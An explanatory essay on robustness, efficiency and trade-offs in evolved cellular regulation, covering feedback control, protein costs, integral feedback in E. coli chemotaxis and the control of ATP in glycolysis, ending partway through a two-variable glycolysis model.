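# Robustness and efficiency in evolved biological regulation

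## What does it mean for a cell to be robust, efficient or well adapted?

Biological regulation is how living cells control their own chemistry. Much of the research on it has used the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which has about 4,000 genes. Most of these genes encode proteins, chains of amino acids that fold into enzymes, pumps, sensors and structural parts. The cell has to keep its many reactions running at compatible rates while its food and surroundings change. It does this with circuits of molecules that switch one another on and off.

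These circuits evolved through natural selection acting on random mutations, and biologists judge the results by several standards. A cell is robust if a specified function keeps working when a specified factor varies. It is efficient if it performs that function with little energy, protein or regulatory machinery. It is well adapted if it multiplies fast relative to its competitors in the conditions where it lives. These standards can conflict. For example, a pump that protects a cell against a poison uses protein even when no poison is present.

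### Feedback and feedforward

The vocabulary of control comes from engineering, and a heated house illustrates most of it. The room temperature is the regulated variable, the temperature on the dial is the set point, and the heat that leaks out through walls and windows is the disturbance. A thermostat compares the room temperature with the set point and turns on the furnace when the room is too cold. Control that measures its result and corrects it in this way is called feedback. The thermostat needs no information about why the room is cold, so it can correct for a frosty night or an open window.

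Feedforward control measures the disturbance and acts before the result changes. The engineering textbook *Basic and Advanced Regulatory Control* describes a household that replaces its thermostat with an outdoor temperature sensor and sets the fuel valve from a schedule that matches valve positions to outdoor temperatures. The furnace can then respond as soon as the outdoor temperature changes. But the schedule has to be right, and the system can't correct for heat lost through an open window because the outdoor sensor doesn't detect it.

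Another textbook chapter, *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, illustrates feedback with a simple model of a car. Each degree of throttle adds 10 mph, and a 1 percent uphill grade subtracts 5 mph. With the throttle fixed to give 65 mph on the flat, the car slows to 60 on the hill. A feedback controller that opens the throttle ten degrees for every 1 mph of shortfall cuts the loss on the hill from 5 mph to about 0.05. A small error remains because the throttle stays open only while there is some shortfall. A higher gain, meaning more throttle per mph of shortfall, would shrink that error, but too much gain makes a loop unstable, as when a microphone squeals.

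It is easy to add feedforward to the same model. A slope sensor that opens the throttle half a degree for each percent of grade cancels the hill exactly. Then suppose the engine weakens, so that each degree of throttle gives 9 mph instead of 10. The speeds, in mph, come out as follows:

| Control | Flat road | 1 percent grade | Flat road, weaker engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed throttle | 65.0 | 60.0 | 58.5 |
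| Feedforward from a slope sensor | 65.0 | 65.0 | 58.5 |
| Feedback from the speedometer | 64.4 | 64.3 | 64.3 |

Feedforward beats feedback on the disturbance it measures and does nothing at all about the engine.

*E. coli* makes its amino acids through chains of enzymes, and in many of these chains the finished amino acid binds to an early enzyme and slows it down. The concentration of the amino acid is the regulated variable, and a burst of protein synthesis that uses it up is a disturbance. The early enzyme both senses the concentration and controls the rate of production. The set point depends on how tightly the amino acid binds and how fast the enzymes work, rather than on a separate part like a thermostat's dial, so a mutation that alters the binding also moves the set point.

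*Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* (Proverbio, Katz and Giordano, 2025) illustrates feedforward regulation with a loop of three genes. Gene 1 activates gene 2 but also represses gene 3, which activates gene 2. A rise in gene 1's product therefore increases gene 2's expression directly and decreases it indirectly. If the two effects match, gene 2's expression hardly changes. *Molecular Signaling Network Motifs Provide a Mechanistic Basis for Cellular Threshold Responses* (2014) describes circuits of this type, along with negative feedback, as common ways cells keep their internal state steady.

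### Robust to what?

Calling a cell robust means little without saying what varies. In control theory, as Proverbio and colleagues explain, a property is robust if it persists across a range of uncertainty that the analyst sets in advance. Biologists often use the word more loosely, and it helps to distinguish three cases. A cell can be robust to changes in its environment, such as temperature, salinity or food. It can be robust to variation in its own components, since the number of copies of a protein differs by chance from one cell to the next. And it can be robust to mutation, which alters or removes components in a way its descendants inherit.

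A circuit can have one of these without another. The slope-sensing car is robust to hills but fragile to changes in its engine. The three-gene loop has the same weakness, because it cancels a disturbance only while its two routes stay matched. Feedback has a different weakness. The physician Marie Csete and the control theorist John Doyle (Csete and Doyle, 2002, in *Reverse Engineering of Biological Complexity*) analysed a small circuit with integral feedback, which acts on the accumulated error and so leaves no lasting error after a constant disturbance. They varied the circuit's gain and its controller's rates a hundredfold, holding one ratio of rates fixed, and the output settled at the same level every time. Yet reversing the sign of a single connection, as a mutation that turned an activator into a repressor would do, typically makes such a circuit unstable.

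In whole organisms, the three kinds of robustness tend to go together. Lehner (2010), in *Genes Confer Similar Robustness to Environmental, Stochastic, and Genetic Perturbations in Yeast*, used data on deletions of nearly all the non-essential yeast genes and found that deletions that made cells more sensitive to one kind of perturbation generally made them more sensitive to the others. This bears on a long dispute, reviewed in *Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability* (2024), over whether selection ever favours robustness to mutation for its own sake or whether it is a by-product of the cell's architecture. Lehner leans towards a by-product explanation, in which selection favours coping with the environment because the benefits are immediate, and robustness to mutation comes along with it.

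A circuit that steadies a concentration from minute to minute can also protect a cell against genetic damage. One example is the inhibition of an enzyme pathway by the amino acid it makes. For the doctoral thesis *Understanding and Engineering Metabolic Feedback Regulation of Amino Acid Metabolism*, Sander and colleagues built seven *E. coli* mutants that lacked this inhibition and compared them with normal cells. They found that the inhibition helps to maintain a reserve of enzyme. Normal cells carry more enzyme than they need, with each molecule held below its full speed. When something cuts the supply of an enzyme, the amino acid runs low, the inhibition relaxes, and the remaining molecules work faster. Selection can also favor robustness to mutation directly, at least in software. *On the possible role of robustness in the evolution of infectious diseases* (2010) describes experiments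 in which self-replicating programs, under high mutation rates, evolved tolerance to mutation even at the expense of faster reproduction.

### What a protein costs

Making a reserve of enzyme takes energy. A cell uses the equivalent of four molecules of ATP, its main energy carrier, to add each amino acid to a protein chain, so assembling a chain of 300 amino acids takes about 1,200 ATP. Martin (2025), in *ATP requirements for growth reveal the bioenergetic impact of mitochondrial symbiosis*, estimates that protein assembly uses about 60 percent of *E. coli*'s energy budget. *Hsp70-associated chaperones have a critical role in buffering protein production costs* (2018) gives a figure of 30 to 50 percent for dividing cells in general.

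Researchers disagree about how much ATP to count for making the amino acids themselves. Martin counts an average of 0.28 ATP each, because the route from sugar to amino acid also yields ATP. The evolutionary biologists Lynch and Marinov count 23.5, because they add the ATP that the cell would have gained by burning the raw materials. *Evolutionary bioenergetics of sporulation* (2026) uses the same kind of accounting, with about 4 ATP used directly and 25 forgone per amino acid. In *Demand-only energetics at 120 ATP per glucose* (2026), Martin objects that if one adds up a whole cell this way, *E. coli* would have to extract about 120 ATP from each molecule of glucose, when roughly 30 is the most it can get. This looks right as a criticism of whole-cell budgets, but Martin also allows that the method can approximate a small extra energy burden, and making a little more of one protein is such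 a burden.

Limits on protein may constrain a cell at least as tightly as energy does. *Implications of proteome allocation constraints for understanding interbacterial antagonism* (Booth, 2026) describes these limits. A bacterium can pack only so much protein into a given volume before everything works worse, and ribosomes, the machines that build proteins, have a top speed. To grow faster, a cell therefore needs more ribosomes, and it has to make less of other proteins to fit them in. In *E. coli*, devoting 1 percent of all protein to something useless slows growth by about 2 percent. The slowdown exceeds 1 percent because about 60 percent of the cell's protein does not shift with growth rate, so the useless protein displaces part of the remaining 40 percent.

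The two-for-one rule holds only for small burdens. If it held for larger ones too, growth would stop when half the protein was useless, but *Hsp70-associated chaperones* reports that bacteria stop growing at 30 percent. Yeast seems hardier. In *Principles of cellular resource allocation revealed by condition-dependent proteome profiling* (2017), strains still grew, though more slowly, when a useless fluorescent protein made up about a quarter of their protein.

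At the other extreme, some cellular machinery slows growth too little to measure. Some bacteria fire a spring-loaded needle into their neighbours, using a weapon built from more than a dozen kinds of protein. Booth calculates that one such weapon takes up between 0.023 and 0.077 percent of *E. coli*'s protein, which should slow growth by at most 0.15 percent. In the experiments Booth reviews, *E. coli* mutants with a disabled weapon grew no faster than bacteria with a working one.

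### Mutation, selection and chance

A disadvantage too small to detect in any laboratory may still matter over thousands of generations. Mutations are heritable changes in an organism's DNA, often copying errors, and they arise regardless of whether they help. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful.

Natural selection happens when carriers of one gene variant leave more descendants than carriers of another, so that the first variant becomes more common. Fitness is the rate at which a type multiplies relative to others. If a type has an advantage of 1 percent per generation, its numbers relative to its rival grow about 2.7-fold in a hundred generations and about 20,000-fold in a thousand. If the environment changes, the long-run growth rate determines which type prevails. Because growth multiplies from one period to the next, a single disastrous period can undo many good ones.

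Which cells die or divide also depends partly on chance, and the resulting random change in the frequency of gene variants is called genetic drift. A useful mutation that exists in only one cell can be lost if that cell happens to die. Drift is stronger in smaller populations. Selection stops refining a trait at the drift barrier, the point where the advantage of further improvement is so slight that drift overwhelms it.

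### Hedged designs and narrowly tuned optima

*Metabolism at Evolutionary Optimal States* (2015) describes the simplest case of how costs and selection shape a cell in a constant environment. The benefit of an enzyme levels off as the cell makes more of it, while the cost keeps rising, so fitness peaks at an intermediate amount. Selection should push the cell towards that peak, and towards similar peaks for everything else it makes, regardless of how well the cell would do in other conditions. The result would be a narrowly tuned optimum, a design that does best in one condition and much worse when the condition changes. A hedged design, by contrast, gives up some performance in the most common condition to do better in others.

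Whether a tuned or a hedged type grows more depends on how often conditions change. Suppose the tuned type doubles in every ordinary period and halves in every bad one, while the hedged type multiplies by 1.8 in ordinary periods and by 1.4 in bad ones. If one period in ten is bad, the tuned type grows 256-fold over ten periods and the hedged type about 278-fold. If only one in twenty is bad, the tuned type grows much more than the hedged type.

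To show that a real cell is hedged, researchers would need to find variants that outgrow it in its most common condition but do worse than it in other conditions that its lineage actually meets. Evolution in a constant laboratory environment should produce such variants without anyone having to design them. If a cell were instead narrowly tuned, hardly any mutation would improve its performance in its usual condition, and a modest change of condition would reduce that performance sharply.

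Neither slow growth nor spare capacity proves that a cell sacrifices performance in its usual condition to do better in others. A cell that grows slowly in its usual condition and gains nothing elsewhere is imperfect, perhaps because of genetic drift. Slow growth in a laboratory flask is also no sacrifice if the cell's ancestors usually met other conditions, as they may have. *Protein overabundance is driven by growth robustness* (2024) finds that a bacterium makes more than it needs of roughly 70 percent of its essential proteins, and explains that a shortage does far more harm than an excess. Since protein numbers vary by chance, a surplus could be optimal even in an environment that never changed. Such a cell would be both robust to variation in its components and finely tuned to one environment.

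*Evolution of Complex Modular Biological Networks* (2008) followed simulated cells as they evolved and measured how well they coped when some of the raw materials in their surroundings went missing. In constant or nearly constant environments, this ability declined as the cells became fitter, but in a changing environment it held nearly steady. Robustness to the removal of parts of the network, by contrast, barely fell in any of the environments. Because the cells were simulated under rules that the researchers chose, the result is more a prediction about real microbes than evidence about them.

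### Is complexity there for robustness?

Csete and Doyle hypothesized in 2002 that most of the complexity of living things serves robustness, and that only a small part of it is necessary for minimal function. They argue by analogy with a Boeing 777, which has 150,000 subsystem modules and roughly 1,000 computers. If nearly all of the modules were removed, the aircraft would still show about the same lift, mass and cruise speed in a wind tunnel. The missing modules would matter only in real flight, with weather and faults. They suggest that *E. coli* is similar. Biologists had classed fewer than 300 of its roughly 4,000 genes as essential, and the rest probably exist for regulation that makes the cell robust.

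The gene count supports a weaker claim than this. "Essential" here means that the cell dies in the laboratory when it loses that one gene, so two genes that can each compensate for the loss of the other both count as dispensable. *Decoupling Environment-Dependent and Independent Genetic Robustness across Bacterial Species* (2010) also notes that whether a cell can do without a gene often depends on the experimental setting. That fits the idea that many genes are useful outside the laboratory, but those genes need not be regulatory. A gene for digesting a rare sugar, for example, widens the cell's diet without regulating anything.

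A rival account traces complexity to the decay of protected components. *Maladaptation and the Paradox of Robustness in Evolution* (Frank 2007) used a mathematical model to show that when a system buffers the faults of its components, selection on those components weakens, and they decay into versions that use fewer resources and perform worse. *Robustness and complexity* (Frank 2023) compares this to data storage. Once engineers could spread copies of data over many disks, they bought cheaper disks that fail more often, and the system could then no longer run safely without the layer that manages the copies. Something similar may have happened in cells. The protein Hsp90 helps other proteins fold, which lets them accumulate mutations that would otherwise spoil their shape, and a cell full of such mutations can no longer do without Hsp90. On this account, removing a protective layer does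 harm even if the layer never gave the cell a lasting benefit, so a harmful deletion is poor evidence that complexity arose for the robustness it brings. Frank admits that compelling biological examples are hard to find, and disk storage remains the best case.

Csete and Doyle add to their hypothesis the corollary that robustness to some disturbances brings fragility to others. In their example, animals depend on oxygen but are also poisoned by it, so they regulate its level closely throughout the body, and a failure of that regulation is lethal. The well-regulated interior also suits parasites, and defence against them requires an immune system, which can attack the body's own tissues. Control theorists have proved a form of the corollary for feedback circuits. Under stated assumptions, a loop that suppresses slow disturbances must amplify some faster ones. Csete and Doyle were more cautious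 about evolution as a whole, writing only that such trade-offs "presumably" dominate it.

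## How does a swimming bacterium keep its sensitivity?

*E. coli* swims with several rotating filaments called flagella. While their motors turn counter-clockwise, the flagella form a bundle and push the cell along a fairly straight run of about a second. When some of the motors switch to clockwise, the bundle breaks up and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second. It then starts another run in a new, random direction.

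In chemotaxis, or movement guided by chemicals, a bacterium steers by changing how often it tumbles. *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*, a chapter of the Biocircuits online course, explains that the cell is too short to compare a chemical's concentration at its two ends. The cell compares concentrations over time instead. If an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, becomes more concentrated as the cell swims, the cell tumbles less often, so runs toward the attractant last longer than runs away from it.

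### From receptor to motor

Receptor proteins in the cell's membrane are joined on the inside to an enzyme called CheA. Active CheA picks up a phosphate group and passes it to a small protein, CheY. With the phosphate attached, CheY binds to the motors and makes them turn clockwise, so the cell tumbles. When attractant binds to a receptor, CheA becomes less active, less CheY carries phosphate, and the cell keeps running.

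A slower process then adjusts the receptors. The enzyme CheR attaches small chemical tags (methyl groups) to them, and the enzyme CheB removes the tags. The more methyl groups a receptor carries, the more active its CheA is at a given level of attractant. CheA also passes phosphate to CheB, which makes CheB work faster. When a rise in attractant makes CheA less active, CheB slows down, and methyl groups build up until CheA is as active as before. Biologists call this recovery "adaptation". It takes minutes and involves no genetic change.

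The return matters because a receptor has a narrow range. *Adaptation in Living Systems* (Tu and Rappel, 2018) reports that an unadjusted receptor can respond over less than a tenfold range of concentrations. Yet *E. coli* can follow gradients over a 100,000-fold range of background concentrations, because methylation shifts the receptor's sensitive range to match the background. If activity stayed low after a lasting rise in attractant, a cell in rich surroundings would almost never tumble, whether conditions were improving or worsening. With adaptation, the pathway's output reflects how fast the concentration is changing rather than how high it is, at least for signals that vary more slowly than about one cycle every three minutes.

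### Integral feedback in the receptor

It is much easier to explain why methylation pushes activity back toward its old level than why it stops exactly there. Earlier models relied on the reaction rates having just the right values. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, proposed a mechanism that works without such tuning.

A stripped-down version needs only two quantities: *A*, the fraction of receptors that are active, and *m*, the average number of methyl groups per receptor. CheR adds methyl groups at a constant rate *R*. CheB removes them only from active receptors, at a rate proportional to *A*:

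d*m*/d*t* = *R* − *B* × *A*

Methylation stops changing only when the activity *A* equals *R*/*B*, which does not depend on the attractant concentration. The concentration determines how many methyl groups the receptors need to reach that activity.

Suppose that CheR adds *R* = 0.12 methyl groups per receptor per minute and CheB removes them at *B* = 0.4 times the activity, so that activity rests at 0.3. Suppose also that each extra methyl group raises activity by 0.5. A dose of attractant immediately cuts activity to 0.1. CheB now removes only 0.04 methyl groups a minute while CheR still adds 0.12, so methylation climbs. Activity is back to 0.23 after five minutes, 0.27 after ten and 0.296 after twenty. Once activity has recovered, the average receptor has gained 0.4 methyl groups, which equals the shortfall in activity added up over time and multiplied by *B*. Because methylation stores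 this accumulated error, the loop is an integral feedback. Unlike the car's speedometer controller, it leaves no lasting error, because the extra methyl groups stay on after the shortfall has gone.

Full recovery depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that CheR is saturated, meaning that it has so many receptors to work on that its speed doesn't depend on how many free sites are left. If its rate were instead 0.06 times the number of free sites, with four sites per receptor and two of them filled at the start, the rate would still be 0.12 before the dose. But it would fall as the sites filled up, and activity would recover only to about 0.25. The second assumption is that CheB acts only on active receptors. If it removed methyl groups from all receptors alike, nothing in the loop would respond to activity, so methylation would never change and activity would stay at 0.1.

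*E. coli* has only about one CheR molecule for every twenty receptor complexes, according to Biocircuits, which is consistent with saturation. Mello and Tu, in *Perfect and near perfect adaptation in a model of bacterial chemotaxis*, call the saturation assumption questionable, but adaptation can be exact without it. If CheR acts only on inactive receptors, its rate is *R* × (1 − *A*), and activity settles at *R*/(*R* + *B*), again whatever the attractant level. In both versions, attractant affects the rates of adding and removing methyl groups only by changing activity. In a fuller model that includes the phosphate reactions, Mello and Tu listed six conditions for exact adaptation. They also found that when some of these conditions fail, adaptation stays nearly exact over a much wider range of reaction rates, partly because the reactions run at very different speeds.

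The full model of Barkai and Leibler gives CheB a maximum speed, so steady activity becomes *K* × *V*<sub>R</sub>/(*V*<sub>B</sub> − *V*<sub>R</sub>), where *V*<sub>R</sub> and *V*<sub>B</sub> are the maximum speeds of CheR and CheB, and *K* is the activity at which CheB runs at half its maximum speed. A balance exists only if *V*<sub>B</sub> is greater than *V*<sub>R</sub>. Barkai and Leibler then simulated thousands of altered versions of the pathway. When they changed every rate and concentration at random by a factor of two, more than 80 percent of the versions still came within 15 percent of perfect adaptation. The time adaptation took varied widely.

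### Varying the proteins in living cells

In *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis*, Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999) tested this in living bacteria. They engineered cells in which a chemical inducer controlled the amount of CheR, filmed them before and after a saturating dose of attractant, and measured how often they tumbled. The following figures come from the published points, as digitised by Biocircuits. Precision compares the tumbling frequency before the dose with the frequency after recovery, and a value of 1 means that the frequency returned exactly to its original level.

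| CheR, relative to normal | Adaptation time (minutes) | Tumbles per second | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 22.0 | 0.19 | 1.13 |
| 0.8 | 13.0 | 0.35 | 1.16 |
| 1.2 | 9.0 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| 2.2 | 4.9 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 3.3 | 3.0 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| 5.7 | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.98 |

As the level of CheR rose roughly 15-fold, adaptation time fell 22-fold and tumbling frequency more than tripled, while precision stayed within about 20 percent of 1 and showed no steady trend. (The text of Biocircuits gives the range of CheR levels as about two orders of magnitude, but its plotted points don't support that.) Cells with no CheR did not tumble.

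The simple model also explains much of the change in adaptation time. A saturating dose inactivates the receptors, so CheB has nothing to act on and methylation rises at a constant rate set by CheR. Doubling CheR should therefore roughly halve the recovery time. Cells with about the normal amount of CheR recovered in 10.3 minutes. From this, the model predicts 4.6 minutes at 2.2 times the normal amount, close to the measured 4.9. At the highest CheR levels, it predicts 1.8 minutes, but the measured time was 1.0.

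Only the exactness of adaptation is robust to variation in the amount of CheR; the tumbling frequency to which the cell returns changes with that amount. Barkai and Leibler point out that this could be useful, since a cell could adjust its tumbling frequency over the long term by making more or less of an enzyme, without disrupting its short-term adaptation.

### Is integral feedback necessary?

Barkai and Leibler did not use the term integral feedback, but Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) showed in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* that it is built into the structure of the Barkai-Leibler model. Yi, Huang and colleagues also argued that robust perfect adaptation always requires some form of integral control.

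For linear systems, Xiao and Doyle (2018), in *Robust Perfect Adaptation in Biomolecular Reaction Networks*, give a proof of the underlying equivalence that takes only a few lines. Let *x* be the list of concentrations in the system, *w* a constant disturbance and *y* the error in the output. The system obeys

d*x*/d*t* = *Mx* + *uw* and *y* = *cx* + *dw*,

where *M*, *u*, *c* and *d* hold fixed coefficients. If the system is stable, it settles where d*x*/d*t* is zero, at *x* = −*M*<sup>−1</sup>*uw*, and the remaining error is (*d* − *cM*<sup>−1</sup>*u*)*w*. Perfect adaptation means that this vanishes for every *w*, so *d* has to equal *cM*<sup>−1</sup>*u*. Now take the weighted sum of concentrations *z* = *cM*<sup>−1</sup>*x*. Its rate of change is *cx* + *cM*<sup>−1</sup>*uw*, which equals *cx* + *dw*, which is *y*. So *z* adds up the error over time. Every stable linear system that adapts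 perfectly to constant disturbances therefore contains an integrator, even if no single molecule plays that part. A similar theorem covers many nonlinear systems under some technical conditions.

Not every such system looks like a feedback loop. Xiao and Doyle discuss a feedforward circuit called the sniffer, in which a signal increases the production of two proteins and the second destroys the first. If the signal doubles, the cell makes the first protein twice as fast and destroys it twice as fast, so its level returns to where it was. A combination of the two concentrations acts as a hidden integrator, at least while the second protein is present. The necessity claim is therefore weaker than it sounds, because it also covers feedforward designs.

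The sniffer, like the slope-sensing car, cancels only the disturbance it measures, which is the signal that drives both proteins. The chemotaxis loop responds to receptor activity, so it can correct for anything that changes that activity, as long as methylation can compensate. Tu and Rappel report that an exhaustive search of three-component networks found only two basic designs that combine a strong response with accurate adaptation, the negative feedback loop and the feedforward loop with opposing routes.

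### Limited range and running costs

For *E. coli* chemotaxis in general, Tu and Rappel put the error that remains after adaptation at 1 to 4 percent of the initial response. The error can be much larger when attractant is plentiful. A receptor has only four sites that the two enzymes use for adaptation, and once most of them are full, CheR can't compensate for any more attractant. Meir, Jakovljevic and colleagues (2010) found in *Precision and Kinetics of Adaptation in Bacterial Chemotaxis* that precision begins to fall at 10 micromolar of MeAsp, a chemical relative of aspartate, as the sites run out. Neumann, Vladimirov and colleagues (2014) also found in *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* that adaptation became steadily less precise at higher concentrations. Kharbanda and Sabass (2024) used a highly idealised model in *Sensory adaptation in a continuum model of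 bacterial chemotaxis* to trace how a finite range of receptor states limits accuracy and affects how much energy adaptation uses.

How precisely cells adapt also depends on the attractant. *The Role of Adaptation in Bacterial Speed Races* (Wong-Ng, Melbinger and colleagues, 2016) describes how cells adapt precisely to aspartate but not to the amino acid serine, although both signals pass through the same pathway from different receptors. Whether *E. coli* loses anything by adapting imprecisely to serine is unclear, because biologists know little about the conditions in which selection acts on chemotaxis.

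Adaptation uses energy even when the surroundings don't change. CheR and CheB keep adding and removing methyl groups, and each methyl group comes from a molecule called SAM that the cell has to make. In a mathematical model of a minimal feedback circuit with random molecular noise, the adapted state collapses unless the circuit keeps using energy, and the rate of energy use jointly limits speed and accuracy. The power required rises in proportion to the speed of adaptation, but only with the logarithm of its accuracy, so each halving of the error requires the same amount of additional power. A cell can therefore save energy with less loss of performance by adapting more slowly than by adapting less accurately. Real cells fit this pattern. As *E. coli* runs out of energy in a nutrient-poor medium, its adaptation slows but remains accurate.

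The bacterium's sensory pathway uses most of its energy to stay ready for changes rather than to respond to them. *Thermodynamic Costs of Information Processing in Sensory Adaptation* (2014) calculates that responding and adapting to a sudden change in attractant, from which the cell gains less than one bit of information, takes about 10 percent of the energy needed to keep the pathway running over the same time.

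### Integrators that leak

An engineer can build an integrator from a capacitor or a few lines of code, but a cell can't simply use the concentration of a molecule as an integrator. Xiao and Doyle explain that an integrator's value has to fall whenever the output is too high, at a speed that depends only on the error. But the fewer molecules of a substance there are, the more slowly the cell loses them, and their concentration can't fall below zero.

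Briat, Gupta and Khammash, in *Antithetic Integral Feedback ensures robust perfect adaptation in noisy biomolecular networks*, proposed a way around this that uses two controller molecules. The cell makes Z1 at a constant rate μ and Z2 at a rate θ*X*, proportional to the output *X*. Z1 drives production of the output. When a Z1 molecule meets a Z2 molecule, they destroy each other, which leaves the difference Z1 − Z2 unchanged. That difference therefore changes only at the rate μ − θ*X*, so it acts as an integrator, and the output settles at μ/θ.

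That holds as long as the controller molecules disappear only by destroying each other. But a growing cell also dilutes them. If it doubles every 30 minutes, every concentration falls by about 2.3 percent a minute unless production makes up for it. If μ is 100 molecules a minute and θ is 1 per minute, the output should settle at 100. If holding it there against some disturbance takes a surplus of 200 molecules of Z1, dilution removes 4.6 of them a minute and the output settles at 95.4. The error grows with the size of the disturbance. Producing both controller molecules ten times as fast would bring the output back to about 99.5.

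But faster production can make the loop unstable. Suppose that Z1 drives production of a protein which in turn drives the output, and that both disappear at rate γ. When Z1 is in excess and the leak is negligible, the loop is stable only if the product of its three production constants, one of which is θ, is less than 2γ³. Multiplying θ by ten multiplies that product by ten, so a steady loop may start to oscillate. *A coarse-grained bacterial cell model for resource-aware analysis and design of synthetic gene circuits* (2024) likewise reports that producing the controller molecules faster reduces the error from leakage but in some cases leads to instability. The chemotaxis loop largely avoids this problem because receptor activity follows methylation almost at once, leaving hardly any delay to cause oscillations.

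Olsman, Baetica and colleagues (2019), in *Hard Limits and Performance Tradeoffs in a Class of Antithetic Integral Feedback Networks*, worked out how the reaction rates of such controllers determine their stability, speed, robustness and error. They relate the trade-offs among these properties using Bode's integral theorem, which also explains why, as mentioned earlier, suppressing slow disturbances amplifies faster ones. The controllers adapt perfectly only to disturbances that last.

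Aoki, Lillacci and colleagues (2019), in *A universal biomolecular integral feedback controller for robust perfect adaptation*, built an antithetic controller in living *E. coli*. They used two proteins from another bacterium that bind and inactivate each other, and made the loop regulate the protein AraC alongside a fluorescent marker. Then they switched on an enzyme that destroys both AraC and the marker. In most of the conditions tested, fluorescence dropped by more than 40 percent in cells without the feedback but showed virtually no change in cells with it. In a version that controlled growth, the cells maintained their growth rate when the temperature fell from 37 to 30°C.

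The fluorescence stayed steady over long periods, so a living cell can run such a loop without visible instability. But adaptation to the destructive enzyme was perfect only over about a threefold range of output levels. Cells also tended to differ more from one another with the controller than without it, because the design holds the average steady while amplifying random variation around it. Aoki and colleagues proved that any controller guaranteeing perfect adaptation for an arbitrary network with random noise must contain this antithetic design. The proof concerns controllers that have to work on networks with unknown parts. The chemotaxis pathway regulates one particular receptor system, so the proof doesn't require it to contain the design.

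### Is the variation between cells useful?

Genetically identical *E. coli* differ markedly in how often they tumble and how fast they adapt. An overview on Encyclopedia.pub attributes these differences to unequal sharing of proteins when a cell divides, bursts of motility gene activity that can last several generations, and noise in the signalling reactions. Barkai and Leibler singled out CheR because a cell has few copies of it. In their model, varying CheR between 100 and 300 molecules changed adaptation time and tumbling frequency together, a correlation that experimenters had already observed in real cells. *Non‐genetic diversity modulates population performance* (2016) describes a direct demonstration that cells engineered to make less CheR tumbled less than cells with more of it.

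Some of this variation probably does little harm. In the simple model, steady activity is *R*/*B*, so a cell with twice the usual amount of both enzymes adapts faster but tumbles at its usual rate. The genes for CheR and CheB lie next to each other and the cell reads them together, which keeps their ratio fairly constant. *Dependence of Bacterial Chemotaxis on Gradient Shape and Adaptation Rate* (2008) reports experiments that varied the two enzymes together in bacteria spreading through agar, a soft gel. All the populations with enzyme levels above a threshold did equally well, but chemotaxis was severely impaired below it. A cell whose average level is well above the threshold can therefore tolerate a lot of chance variation.

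Variety among cells may also be useful. Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014), in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, found that no single combination of settings climbs every gradient best. A varied population would always contain some cells that suit the gradient at hand, but that alone doesn't make variety better than a good compromise. Suppose a compromise design climbs each of two gradients at 60 percent of the maximum speed, while each specialist reaches 100 percent in one gradient and 10 percent in the other. An even mixture of the two specialists then averages 55 percent in both gradients, slightly less than a uniform population of the compromise design. The mixture does better if the first cells to reach the food get most of it, because half of its cells travel at full speed in either gradient.

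Comparison with another species suggests that the variation is not inevitable. *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis* (2004) models the pathway of the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, which has two additional feedback loops, and predicts that its steady signal and adaptation time are insensitive to the amounts of CheR and CheB. If the model is right, evolution can suppress this kind of variation but has not done so in *E. coli*. That could be because the variation is useful, or because the extra loops would harm *E. coli* more than the added steadiness would help it. For now, the safer interpretation is that the variation is noise that *E. coli* tolerates. To establish that it is bet hedging, researchers would have to show that a varied population outgrows a uniform one with the best compromise settings, in the mix of gradients that *E. coli* encounters in nature.

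## Why does the breakdown of sugar oscillate?

Unlike the chemotaxis loop, glycolysis has a delay built into its chemistry. This ten-step breakdown of glucose supplies ATP to cells from bacteria to humans, and under some conditions the levels of its intermediates rise and fall regularly. Biologists have studied these oscillations in yeast since the 1950s, often by tracking NADH, an electron carrier that glycolysis produces and that fluoresces under ultraviolet light. According to *Emergence of collective oscillations in adaptive cells*, a cycle typically takes 30 to 40 seconds in intact yeast cells and two minutes or more in extracts of broken cells.

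Chandra, Buzi and Doyle (2011), in *Glycolytic Oscillations and Limits on Robust Efficiency*, argued that using few, simple enzymes to keep its ATP level steady brings a cell close to oscillating, whether or not the oscillation benefits it. They disagreed with researchers who think the oscillation saves energy and with those who regard it as a "frozen accident" of evolution.

### Spending ATP to make ATP

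For each molecule of glucose, a cell uses two ATP in the early steps of glycolysis and makes four in the later ones. *The return of metabolism* (Grüning, Agostini and colleagues, 2025) explains that the first ATP attaches a phosphate group to the sugar, which keeps it from leaking out of the cell. In the third step, the enzyme phosphofructokinase (PFK) uses a second ATP and commits the sugar to glycolysis. *Linear Control Analysis of the Autocatalytic Glycolysis System* (Chandra, Buzi and Doyle) points out that the cell has to use ATP first because some of the intermediates contain more energy than glucose does.

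A process that needs its own product to run is autocatalytic. Autocatalysis makes ATP hard to control for two reasons. The first is that it amplifies deviations. A cell with slightly too much ATP would run the early steps faster and soon have even more, while a cell with too little would slow down and run out.

The second is that every correction starts in the wrong direction. When ATP is low, the cell has to speed up the early steps, and those steps use ATP. The level drops further before the later steps replace the ATP that was used, which makes the level awkward to control.

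Cells counter the runaway with feedback. PFK uses ATP as a raw material, but high concentrations of ATP also inhibit the enzyme. AMP, which becomes more plentiful when ATP runs low, activates PFK. ATP also inhibits pyruvate kinase (PK), the last enzyme in the pathway. Most earlier models left out the inhibition of PK, although it matters a good deal.

### A model with two variables

Chandra and colleagues reduced glycolysis to the ATP level *y* and a single pool of intermediates *x*. PFK uses ATP to fill the pool, PK empties the pool to make ATP, and the rest of the cell consumes ATP:

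d*x*/d*t* = PFK − PK

d*y*/d*t* = −*q* × PFK + (*q* + 1) × PK − (1 + δ)

The two enzymes run at the rates

PFK = 2*y*<sup>*a*</sup>/(1 + *y*<sup>2*h*</sup>) and PK = 2*kx*/(1 + *y*<sup>2*g*</sup>).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *q* is the ATP invested for each ATP gained on balance. Glycolysis invests two to gain two, so *q* = 1.
- *a* is how strongly extra ATP speeds up PFK as a raw material, normally 1.
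- *h* is how strongly ATP inhibits PFK.
- *g* is how strongly ATP inhibits PK.
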